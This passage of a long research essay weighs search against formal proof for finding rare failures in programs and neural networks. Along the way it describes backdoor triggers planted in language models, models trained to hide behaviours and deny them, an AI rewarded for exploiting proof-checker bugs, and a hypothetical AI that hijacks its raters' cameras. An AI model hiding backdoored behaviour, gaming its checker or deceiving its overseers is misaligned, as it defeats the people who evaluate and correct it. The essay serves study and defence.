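The certificates also come mostly from fairly simple networks. Transformers, which modern language models and many image models use, rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input together. As a result, there is no fixed limit on how much a small change to the input can affect the output. Researchers have designed versions of attention that avoid this, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against changes as large as those that convolutional networks can handle.

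## What does software testing show about search and proof?

A proof about an ordinary program can cover every input the program accepts, while a certificate for an image classifier covers only small changes to one picture, so proof should work better for software than for image classification. Testers have found almost no bugs in the parts of programs that proofs cover, but many just outside them. The tools that find the most bugs now combine search with the kind of reasoning used in proofs.

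### Four ways to examine five lines of code

This program crashes on exactly one of the 4.3 billion numbers it might read:

```
1  read a 32-bit whole number x
2  y = 0
3  if x equals 780234, set y = 1
4  z = 100 / (1 - y)
5  print z
```

If x is 780,234, line 4 divides by zero.

Most modern fuzzers start with a few sample inputs, make small random changes to them, such as flipping a bit or adding 1 to a value, and run the program on the results. They record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new code as starting points for further changes. This program follows the same path for every wrong value of x, so no wrong value gives the fuzzer a better starting point than any other.

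Symbolic execution runs the program with a symbol in place of x. At line 3 it follows both branches and records the condition for each, x = 780,234 for one and x ≠ 780,234 for the other. A constraint solver, a program that solves logical and arithmetic problems, then finds a number that meets each condition. These two tests cover the whole program, and one crashes it. However, each further "if" can double the number of routes, just as each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases a network verifier has to check.

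Model checking considers every state a program can reach and either shows that none breaks a given rule or reports one that does. Bounded model checking turns the whole program into one formula. Here the formula would be satisfied by any x that makes 1 − y equal zero, where y is 1 when x is 780,234 and 0 otherwise, so the solver would return 780,234. The checker follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it may miss a bug that appears later. Beyer and Lemberger (2017) note in *Software Verification* that one such tool, CBMC, assumed a program was safe if it found no bug within this limit.

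In full formal verification, a programmer writes a specification of what the program should do and a proof that it does so, and a computer checks the proof. For example, the specification might require the program to print 100 for every 32-bit x. The proof would fail at line 3. Once the programmer deleted that line, the proof would cover all 4.3 billion inputs without anyone running the program. But the proof would still depend on the compiler translating the program correctly and on the code that reads x working as described.

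Symbolic execution and model checking have features of both search and proof. When they find a bug, they produce a failing input, as any search does. But they find that input by reasoning about the code, and sometimes the same reasoning can show that no failing input exists.

### How long it takes to get past one check

At 10,000 runs a second, randomly guessing 32-bit numbers takes about five days on average to hit 780,234. With 64-bit numbers, it takes about 58 million years, or 58,000 years on a thousand computers.

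Fuzzers can avoid most of this work if they can detect when a guess is partly right. Suppose the program checked the four bytes of x one at a time, with a separate "if" for each. Each correct byte would reach new code, so the fuzzer would keep it and work on the next. If every run changes one randomly chosen byte to a random value, the fuzzer needs about 4,100 runs, which take less than half a second. For 64 bits, it needs about 16,000. Some fuzzers create these steps by splitting a large comparison into smaller ones.

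Comparison tracking is faster still. The fuzzer records the two values that the program compares at line 3, say 5 and 780,234. It finds the 5 in its input, replaces it with 780,234 and crashes the program on the next run. This works as well with 64-bit values.

Copying fails if the program first transforms x. Suppose line 3 checks whether 3x + 7 equals 2,340,709. Putting 2,340,709 into the input doesn't help, but a constraint solver can work backwards to 780,234. Hybrid fuzzers therefore run quick random tests until they stop reaching new code, pass the check that blocks them to a solver, and then resume fuzzing from the solver's answer.

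| Check at line 3 | Random guessing | Comparison tracking | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| x equals a 32-bit value | About 5 days | A few runs | Succeeds |
| x equals a 64-bit value | About 58 million years | A few runs | Succeeds |
| 3x + 7 equals a 32-bit value | About 5 days | Fails | Succeeds |
| The SHA-256 hash of a long password equals a stored value | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last check stops every method, for the same reason that a hash hides a trigger in a neural network. The password has to be long, because a fuzzer could hash every 32-bit number in about five days. Testers with the source code can still delete the check and fuzz the code after it. They would then know that the program contains a crash, but they couldn't produce the password that causes it. Latent adversarial training takes a similar shortcut with a model's activations.

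### When cheap random tests beat clever ones

Symbolic execution needs very few tests, but each takes longer than a random test because the tool has to analyse the code. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul calculated how much longer a test can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

Böhme and Paul divide a program's inputs into k groups, so that the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. A random test takes one unit of time but may land in a group already tested, while an ideal systematic test takes c units and always lands in a new group. They define confidence as the share of all inputs that belong to groups already tested.

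For example, suppose a program has 100 groups of equal size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. Covering 80% of the inputs takes 80 systematic tests, or 160 units of time. Random testing also covers about 80% in that time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80. It is ahead before that point and behind after it, because more and more of its tests repeat groups it has already covered.

When the groups have different sizes, the break-even point varies from program to program. But Böhme and Paul show that for confidence levels x of about 63% or more, random testing gets there first on average in every program if c is greater than roughly

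1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. At 90% confidence the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41. At 99% the limit is about 37. Systematic testing usually has less leeway than this. In simulations for Böhme and Paul's *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), the break-even cost at 99% confidence was never more than 7.

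Random testing and symbolic execution can also be compared by how much each finds in a fixed time. Suppose a program has a million possible routes, and the rarest is taken by one input in 100 million. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester has an hour, random testing is expected to cover more routes than symbolic execution when symbolic execution takes more than about a second per test.

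The two measures give opposite answers for the five-line program, which has one group of 4.3 billion harmless inputs and another containing only 780,234, the input that causes the crash. A single random test almost certainly gives a confidence of more than 99.9999999% without finding the crash, so this kind of confidence offers little reassurance to someone worried about one catastrophic input. If the goal is to find the error, a systematic test could take about two and a half days and still do as well as random testing at 10,000 runs a second.

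The simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. When a program had a few huge groups and very many tiny ones, 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of 20 errors on average. Systematic testing could take 100 times as long per test as random testing and still find as many errors. Böhme and Paul also tried starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once new discoveries became rare. This generally did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

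The ideal systematic tester works from the true groups, so it would eventually prove the program correct. Real tools have to approximate the groups, so they test some repeatedly and miss others. To beat random testing, they therefore have to be even faster than the calculation suggests.

### Fuzzing compilers, including a verified one

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 C compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). One bug made a version of the popular compiler GCC treat 1 as greater than 255.

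Each of these random programs printed a number that summarised its results, and the team compared the numbers from several compilers, so nobody had to work out the correct output in advance. If one compiler disagreed with the rest, it was probably wrong. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. The comparison works only if a program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard doesn't define any result, as well as any reliance on 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

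In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Within a few hours of testing, all five commercial compilers had crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. The random programs reached little GCC or LLVM code that existing tests had not already reached. They exposed bugs mostly by using already-tested code in unusual combinations, so a fuzzer that kept only programs reaching new code might have discarded them.

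CompCert was the exception. Its developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. It also found two bugs caused by CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof therefore allowed CompCert to exceed that limit, and the assembler rejected the faulty instruction.

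A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find any wrong translations, despite about six years of processor time spent trying. CompCert's main developer had also responded to the earlier bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end.

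Random testing found more than 325 bugs and the proof found none, but those counts leave out the bugs the proof had prevented, which were the kind random testing kept finding in other compilers. Random testing had also shown where the proof needed to be extended. Yang and colleagues didn't think verification could replace testing for ordinary compilers, because the developers of those compilers had often never written down precisely what each part was supposed to do.

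### Where verified systems still fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in programs that keep copies of data on several servers. These programs are notoriously hard to get right because messages can arrive late or out of order and any server can crash at any time. The team read the code of three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and tested them with methods that included fuzzing the network and file system.

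Researchers found 16 bugs in formally verified server software. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, despite looking for more than eight months. Many of the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems were in the protocols.

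Most of the 16 bugs came from a false assumption about the environment the systems ran in. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a server would always receive a client's request in one piece, and it crashed when only part arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. One bug in IronFleet's tools was more worrying, because interrupting the verifier at the wrong moment could make it report that an incorrect program was correct.

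The connecting code, specifications and helper scripts typically came to a few hundred lines, compared with tens of thousands for each whole system. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing toolkit that focuses on these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The bugs' locations suggest that proof makes search easier by reducing the areas testers need to check, although three prototypes are a small sample.

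Proving a design correct gives less protection than proving the code correct. Many programmers have implemented the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, without verifying their code. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, has found bugs in such implementations, but thinks there would have been far more without a specification.

### A ranking that reversed

In 2017, Beyer and Lemberger compared four model checkers with six test generators, including a fuzzer and the symbolic execution tool KLEE, at finding bugs in the same 5,693 C programs. Every program had the same simple specification, that it must never call a certain error function. They counted a bug only if they could confirm it. The model checkers found substantially more bugs in less time.

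*Six years later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2025) repeated the comparison with results from two annual competitions held in 2023, one for test generators and one for model checkers. The earlier ranking reversed on 1,173 programs with known bugs, where each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tool | Entered as | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFuzz | Test generator | 964 |
| FuSeBMC | Test generator | 939 |
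| PeSCo | Model checker | 667 |
| VeriFuzz | Model checker | 615 |
| KLEE | Test generator | 541 |
| PRTest (random testing) | Test generator | 293 |

VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC both combine fuzzing with bounded model checking, so it would be misleading to call this a win for search over formal methods. Random testing alone found only a quarter of the bugs. VeriFuzz found 297 more bugs than PeSCo, and programs derived from hardware designs accounted for 210 of that difference. No tool found 166 of the bugs, and 152 of those were in the same hardware group.

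Some of the reversal may be due to differences in what the tools were set up to do. In 2017, Beyer and Lemberger configured the test generators themselves and didn't tune them to look for the error function. In the 2023 competition, developers configured their own tools and knew the programs in advance. On 679 of the programs, KLEE found 541 bugs when configured to look for the error but only 285 when configured to cover as much code as possible. Several of the model checkers were built mainly to prove programs correct. The comparison didn't measure this ability, since every program in it had a bug.

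Test-Comp, the competition for test generators, has continued to grow. *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing (Report on Test-Comp 2026)* (Beyer, 2026) describes a benchmark of 16,217 tasks. Results from SoSy-Lab (2026), the research group behind the competition, put FuSeBMC in first place. It scored 1,486 out of 1,895 on finding known bugs, compared with 1,151 for Symbiotic and 1,123 for Fizzer. Scores for covering code were much closer, with FuSeBMC at 8,237 out of 14,322 and the next two tools at 8,121 and 7,967. FuSeBMC fell well short of full marks even though its developers could study the programs beforehand.

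### AI has made both search and proof cheaper

Csmith's developers spent three years looking for compiler bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. AI agents can now do some of this work overnight and can also write proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes a test of AI bug-finding against AI-written proofs.

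Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format.

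The blogger gave the program to a Claude agent, along with a fuzzer and several tools for detecting memory errors. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up after learning that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but the agent found two bugs outside it.

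The first bug was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading the details of a compressed file. The code used the file's stated size without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean itself. To store n bytes, Lean reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n was the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. Lean would then reserve only 23 bytes and could write far more than that into them, an error of the kind attackers use to take over programs. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so any program written in Lean could inherit it, however good the program's own proofs were. Random guessing would almost never find such a number, but testers and fuzzers routinely try the largest possible values.

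This one case doesn't show whether AI is reducing the cost of search faster than the cost of proof. According to kirancodes.me, the cost of finding security bugs is collapsing, which makes existing unverified software more dangerous. If AI also makes proofs cheap enough, developers could verify code that was once too expensive to verify. In Böhme and Paul's terms, AI could reduce c, the extra time a systematic test takes, but it could also make random tests more productive.

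When proofs are easy to produce, the programs that check them also face greater demands. In July 2026, someone published an apparent disproof in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and that an independent checker also accepted the disproof. A programmer identified the trick three days later.

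In September, the security company Trail of Bits used another Lean bug to get a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepted (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anthropic's genuine computer-checked proof is 13 million lines long, which is too long for anyone to read, so people have to rely on the checker, although they can rerun the proof after each fix to the checker. An AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to find such bugs before people do.

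### What carries over to neural networks

The guarded branch is a good model of a hidden trigger because searching for either depends on signs of partial progress, such as a correct byte for the branch or a rising logit for the trigger. Combining methods has also worked well, both in software testing, with hybrid fuzzers, and in machine learning, with certified training that mixes attacks with interval bounds.

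Proofs also leave similar gaps in both fields. The usual certificates don't cover rotated pictures, just as the proofs about software didn't cover unreliable networks and faulty runtimes. It makes sense to concentrate testing on what the proof assumes.

But fuzzers and solvers depend on a structure that neural networks lack. The number 780,234 appears in the program's code and is used by a specific "if", whereas a trained network has no such line to inspect. Code coverage is useless as a guide because every input passes through the same multiplications, so a single run covers all the code. Treating each ReLU as an "if" creates the opposite problem. A network with 1,000 ReLUs could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ routes, so nearly every input might take a new one, and a fuzzer that kept all those inputs would have no guidance.

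A programmer can delete a faulty line without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a network to fix one failure may change its behaviour on other inputs. Verifying a program also needn't make its answers worse, whereas certified training usually makes an image classifier less accurate.

The biggest difference is that software often has a specification. "Never divide by zero" and "decompressing returns the original data" are short statements that a computer can check. Some small networks have rules of this kind, such as the car-collision network with 500 properties that a verifier could test. A chatbot might be required never to help anyone commit a serious crime. Nobody knows how to write that requirement as a formula, so even if researchers could prove theorems about the largest language models, they would first have to decide what to prove.

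Search needs much less of a specification than proof does. A fuzzer can report any crash, and a red team can recognise a harmful answer without defining harm in general. This gives search an advantage on language models that doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. But someone still has to judge the answers, and Csmith's method of comparing different compilers' outputs is hard to copy. Two chatbots can give different answers that are both acceptable, and they may share the same faults if they learned from similar data, whereas unrelated compilers almost never shared faults.

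Developers can write specifications for the ordinary software around a model. For example, they could prove that an AI agent's commands can't reach certain files without a person's approval. Such a proof would hold whatever the model did, including on inputs that no search could find, as long as its assumptions about the operating system and hardware were correct. It couldn't prevent harm from commands that the rules allow or that a person approves by mistake.

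## Which benchmarks give both kinds of method a fair test?

Most of the experiments so far scored methods on failures that search could find. Supporters of worst-case methods can object that such a test favours search and can't show whether another method would have caught the failures that search missed.

Planting failures that search can't find doesn't make a benchmark fair, because the people who build it have then decided in advance that search will lose. A cryptographic trigger, for example, is designed so that no search can find it, but that result doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a trigger. Advocates of search can also argue that if a method loses wherever we can check the answers, we have little reason to trust it where we can't.

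Both objections hold, so neither kind of benchmark is enough alone. A better test would start with failures that search can find and gradually make them harder to find until search fails, changing as little else as possible. If a method is accurate on the easy failures and stays accurate after search fails, we have a reason to trust it on failures that nobody can find.

### Scoring an estimate that nobody can check by sampling

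Random sampling needs about 100/p runs to measure a probability p to within about 10%. If p is 10⁻⁹, that is 100 billion runs. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, it is 10¹⁷ runs, which would take more than 3,000 years at a million runs a second. When the randomness is in the model's response, experimenters can sometimes calculate p from the model's token probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did. When the failure depends on a rare input, experimenters have to build the failure so that they can calculate its probability from the design.

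Suppose a model misbehaves only if five particular words appear in five particular positions, and each position holds a random word from a list of 1,000. The probability of misbehavior is 1,000⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which anyone can calculate without running the model. The hardest tests are therefore artificial. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives the usual argument for accepting such tests, that experimenters who know the trigger can check whether an explanation of the model is right. It also notes that not all real faults will resemble planted ones, so such a test is only a basic sanity check.

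### Planted bugs in ordinary software

Fuzzing researchers have the most experience with planted failures. A tool called LAVA runs a program on a sample input and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds a check that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes hold a chosen value. LAVA-M is a set of four small programs with more than 2,000 bugs planted this way. When an input triggers a bug, the program reports which one, so testers know exactly how many bugs a fuzzer has found and missed.

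*Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) explains that each LAVA-M bug needs a particular four-byte value, which a blind guess would hit once in 4.3 billion tries. Comparison tracking gets past this check in a few runs, because it is the same kind of check as the one for 780,234 in the five-line program. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues noted that LAVA's developers had since found all the LAVA-M bugs with relatively simple techniques. Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study of whether the planted bugs resembled real ones.

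In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs contained both planted bugs and a total of 50 previously reported real bugs. In the versions of these programs listed with the real bugs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the real ones.

The likely reason is that LAVA normally plants bugs along a route the program took when run on a sample input, so they sit close to code that fuzzers reach easily, while the real bugs were much further away. LAVA can also plant bugs just beyond the code that earlier inputs reached. It planted 97 of these in a program that decodes JPEG images, and the fuzzers found one. However, LAVA doesn't supply a crashing input for bugs of this kind, so it's unknown how many of the other 96 can be triggered.

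A benchmark of easy bugs could still rank fuzzers correctly. Bundt and colleagues found that combining fuzzing with symbolic execution was very effective on planted bugs, whose conditions are equations that a solver can handle. But every fuzzer scored zero on the real bugs, so we can't tell from these results whether the planted bugs ranked the fuzzers correctly.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found that 26 had used LAVA-M. They report that researchers now consider the benchmark flawed, and that some recent papers include it only to allow comparison with older results.

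Collections of real bugs are also biased, because they contain only bugs that somebody has already found. *Magma* (2020) puts real bugs from older versions of programs back into current ones, so the bugs are realistic and testers know which ones are present, but it still has this bias. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a program that reads structured text, with a bug list compiled using a simple random fuzzer. Random inputs rarely get past the code that checks the text's format, so most of the listed bugs would be in that code. A better fuzzer that reaches the rest of the program would then score worse. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the realism of planted bugs as still a matter of debate.

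The gap between planted and real bugs also appears when AI models search for them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models on reviewing code for computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made by accident when writing the code, but only nine of 504 planted in the same designs by changing a single operator. A changed operator can be spotted on its own, while the accidental bugs were in code that looked right throughout.

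### Planted triggers in language models

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 asked entrants to recover triggers planted in language models. The organisers trained the models to produce 100 harmful outputs, such as a command that would damage a computer, each in response to ten different trigger texts. Entrants received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after this training. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

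*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores the organisers used. The first measured how reliably an entrant's inputs produced the required outputs, and the winning team got 0.987 out of 1. The second, recall, measured how closely the inputs matched the real triggers. The winning team got 0.167 for recall, while random sentences in a similar style would get between 0.14 and 0.17 through chance overlaps in wording. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one of the tracks, state in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant identified the intended triggers.

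When Straznickas and colleagues started their attack from a planted trigger, about two-thirds of the time the attack found a nearby input that was better at producing the target output. An attack that searches for the most effective input will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger.

Search could nearly always show that the model was able to produce a given command, which is what a developer most needs to know when deciding whether to release it, but it was useless for working out what the attacker had planted. The contest didn't test whether entrants could tell a tampered model from a clean one, a task that Straznickas and colleagues expected to be much easier.

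The accidental triggers also make it harder to plant a failure with a known probability. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the same harmful behaviour. If experimenters calculate the probability from the planted trigger alone, their reference value will be too low, and they will penalise an estimator that correctly counts the other triggers.

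Later work has kept the contest's approach and run into the same difficulty. The contest for code-writing models described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025) used the same two scores. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the 2023 results and casts doubt on whether existing methods of reconstructing triggers are reliable enough for auditing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is more encouraging about detection, because such methods perfectly separated tampered models from clean ones in one round with language models. But they assume a small, consistent trigger, an assumption that the report estimates holds for more than half of the programme's test sets. The report warns that the methods can fail when several triggers produce the same output or when a trigger looks like normal text.

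Other researchers have planted general tendencies instead of exact triggers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% of the time using a tool that got another model to write many varied prompts. Its success rate was lower with every tool that examined the model's internals than with the prompt-writing tool.

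However, the value of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In one group of models trained on documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference in models trained on example conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers a likely explanation. Training a model on many similar texts shifts its activations even on unrelated text. An agent that could see this shift was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift. A benchmark of narrowly trained models can therefore overstate how well methods that read activations work, much as LAVA-M did for comparison tracking.

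Reading activations can also expose a planted behaviour without recovering its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. One suspect model answered obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. The difference was about 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with such praise, compared with 3.7 on prompts that only resembled it.

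The near-miss figure is more important, because a tester is unlikely to have the trigger itself. But Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of trigger-like prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but a trigger that the model recognises by its hash has no near misses to include.

### Which inputs should count?

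Whoever builds a benchmark must decide what an attacker may do, and that decision can favour one kind of method. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned the usual rule for images, which allows only small changes to each pixel. They argued that real attackers seldom face such a limit. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The small-change rule suits methods that rely on proof because intervals can describe the allowed changes exactly, whereas nobody knows how to write a theorem that covers everything a real attacker might do.

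Carlini and colleagues partly answer this question in their advice on evaluating defences. They treat measuring worst-case behaviour as a legitimate aim, separate from stopping real attackers. A test with small pixel changes can serve that aim, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence of protection against vandals. They also ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which lets readers see how much of a method's lead comes from the test's rules.

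Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the problems less clearly defined and the results harder to evaluate. Mistakes in judging long answers also affect the score. Benchmark designers can avoid these mistakes by defining failure as the output of one particular token or an exact command, as Wu and Hilton did, and as the Trojan Detection Challenge did. The scores are then clear, but they measure something much simpler than harm.

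### Small trained networks with nothing planted in them

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), involves no planting. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough for random sampling to measure their error rates with little compute. ARC has given most attention to the networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The challenge is to calculate from the weights how often a network is right on random lists.

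The simplest of these has ten parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. From its weights, ARC worked out where its answer switches from one position to the other, and used this to calculate almost exactly the right error rate in a handful of operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers, ARC's analysis was roughly as efficient as sampling. For a 432-parameter network that takes ten, ARC could explain what several neurons did but couldn't turn this into an estimate that competed with sampling. ARC has posed this last problem as an open challenge and would regard a solution as a major breakthrough.

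Neither side can easily dismiss this test, because the errors came from ordinary training, ARC chose the networks as a challenge for its own approach, and the baseline is plain random sampling. The test shows whether a method can interpret trained weights, but it doesn't show whether the method can estimate rare failures, because the 432-parameter network is wrong on about one list in 21.

### A checklist

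A fair comparison would meet at least these conditions:

1. Give every method the same compute and count all of it. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that divided resources unequally. In four of them, the new fuzzer got extra time to prepare before the clock started. Straznickas and colleagues criticise a comparison that matched two attacks by running time, although one used a single processor and the other also made many calls to GPT-4.
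2. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.068 for producing the required outputs when Maloyan and colleagues used the public code, while the winning team's improved version scored 0.987. A rival method could have beaten the public code easily and still been far worse than search.
3. Choose the failures before the methods. When Schloegel and colleagues re-examined a fuzzer called MemLock, it found the crashes claimed for one program only after they lowered a memory limit, a change that the original paper hadn't mentioned. Klees and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of programs with a part that changes often, so that developers can't tailor their tools to it.
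4. Report natural and planted failures separately, and plant them in more than one way. An average over both would have hidden the zero in Bundt and colleagues' results.
5. Use several scoring rules, and decide beforehand how to treat an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu reversed the ranking of the rare-output methods by changing how they scored them. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments, a standard rule counted more than 57,000 crashes as distinct, but they came from only nine bugs.
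6. Repeat each run. In one comparison by Klees and colleagues, a single run of the fuzzer AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of its successor AFLFast found 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 and about 1,250. Three runs each are too few, because even if two fuzzers are equally good, one will win all the pairings by chance one time in ten.
7. Vary the difficulty until search fails. The easiest level should be one where brute force works, to show that the test itself is sound. A single setting can decide the winner, as it did when ARC's estimation contest moved to wider, shallower networks.

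A method can lose under all these conditions and still contain a good idea. In its contest, ARC offered a separate prize for the entry that most improved understanding of how to estimate a network's output. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that entries relying heavily on sampling or fitted constants are of less interest. A separate prize lets organisers encourage a line of research without changing the scoring to favour it.

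### A trigger that grows one word at a time

A benchmark for rare outputs that follows the checklist could use inputs of 20 random words from a list of 1,000. Experimenters would take a small trained language model, add an output token that stands for the catastrophe, and build a check into the network by hand. The model would output the token only if k particular words appear in k particular positions, so the probability is exactly 1,000⁻ᵏ. Building the check by hand avoids the accidental triggers that fine-tuning can create. Each method would get as much compute as 65,536 runs of the model.

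At each length, the experimenters build three versions:

- In the graded version, each correct word raises the token's logit, though the token wins only when all the words are right.
- In the all-or-nothing version, the logit stays the same until every word is right.
- In the hashed version, the model outputs the token if the first 10k bits of the input's SHA-256 hash match a fixed pattern. The probability is about the same, since ten bits match once in 1,024 tries, but the weights contain no trigger words to read.

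Search should do well on the graded version at any length. It can try all 1,000 words in each of the 20 positions, which takes 20,000 runs, and use the rest of its budget to estimate the probability. If the model gives no sign of partial progress, search has to guess, and its chances fall quickly:

| Trigger length | Probability | Chance that 65,536 random inputs include a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10⁻³ | Almost certain |
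| 2 words | 10⁻⁶ | About 6% |
| 3 words | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 15,000 |
| 4 words | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 15 million |
| 5 words | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 15 billion |

Some models should contain a check that can never succeed because it requires two different words in the same position. Otherwise, a method could get the right answer by counting the words in the check without working out whether they can occur together. Entrants shouldn't know which models these are or how long any trigger is.

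The experimenters also need models that learned their triggers through ordinary fine-tuning. For one-word and two-word triggers, running the model on 4.3 billion random inputs would give an accurate probability of failure, including failures from accidental triggers. Longer triggers can still test search, because an input that makes the model fail proves that it can fail, even if the probability is unknown. Wu and Hilton's rare tokens could supply the natural cases. The organisers should define success before running any method, for example as nine out of ten estimates falling within a factor of ten of the true value.

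The best result for worst-case methods would be accurate estimates on both the fine-tuned models and all-or-nothing and hashed triggers of three words or more. Success on the hand-built checks alone would count for much less, since the experimenters may have made them unusually easy to read. If a method's accuracy collapses at the same trigger length as that of search, the method has failed at the task that was supposed to justify it, and a good score on shorter triggers wouldn't make up for that.

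The best result for search would be that it keeps finding failing inputs in the fine-tuned models as the triggers get longer. That would suggest that ordinary training leaves signs of partial progress, and that all-or-nothing triggers are mostly a product of deliberate design. If search instead fails on fine-tuned triggers of two or three words, its record on natural rare tokens is a poor guide to hidden triggers. If every method fails on them, a developer can't use any method's estimate as evidence that a model has no such trigger.

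## How much should a provable worst case count against a losing record?

Search has usually won on failures that people can find, but there are theoretical reasons to expect it to miss others. Nobody has yet run a benchmark that makes failures harder to find until search stops finding them, so developers have to choose their methods without that evidence. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the experimental record and the theory.

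### One plausible failure is enough

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, argues for taking the worst case very seriously. He wants a way to train AI that won't strategically deceive people or resist correction, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He alternates between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a deceptive system. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if it may never come true.

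For example, suppose people train an AI by rating videos that predict the results of its plans. The AI might come to understand the cameras better than the raters do. It could then find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows a fake scene that the raters like better than any real outcome. Christiano was far from certain that this would happen, but the scenario didn't contradict anything known about the world, so the method failed the test.

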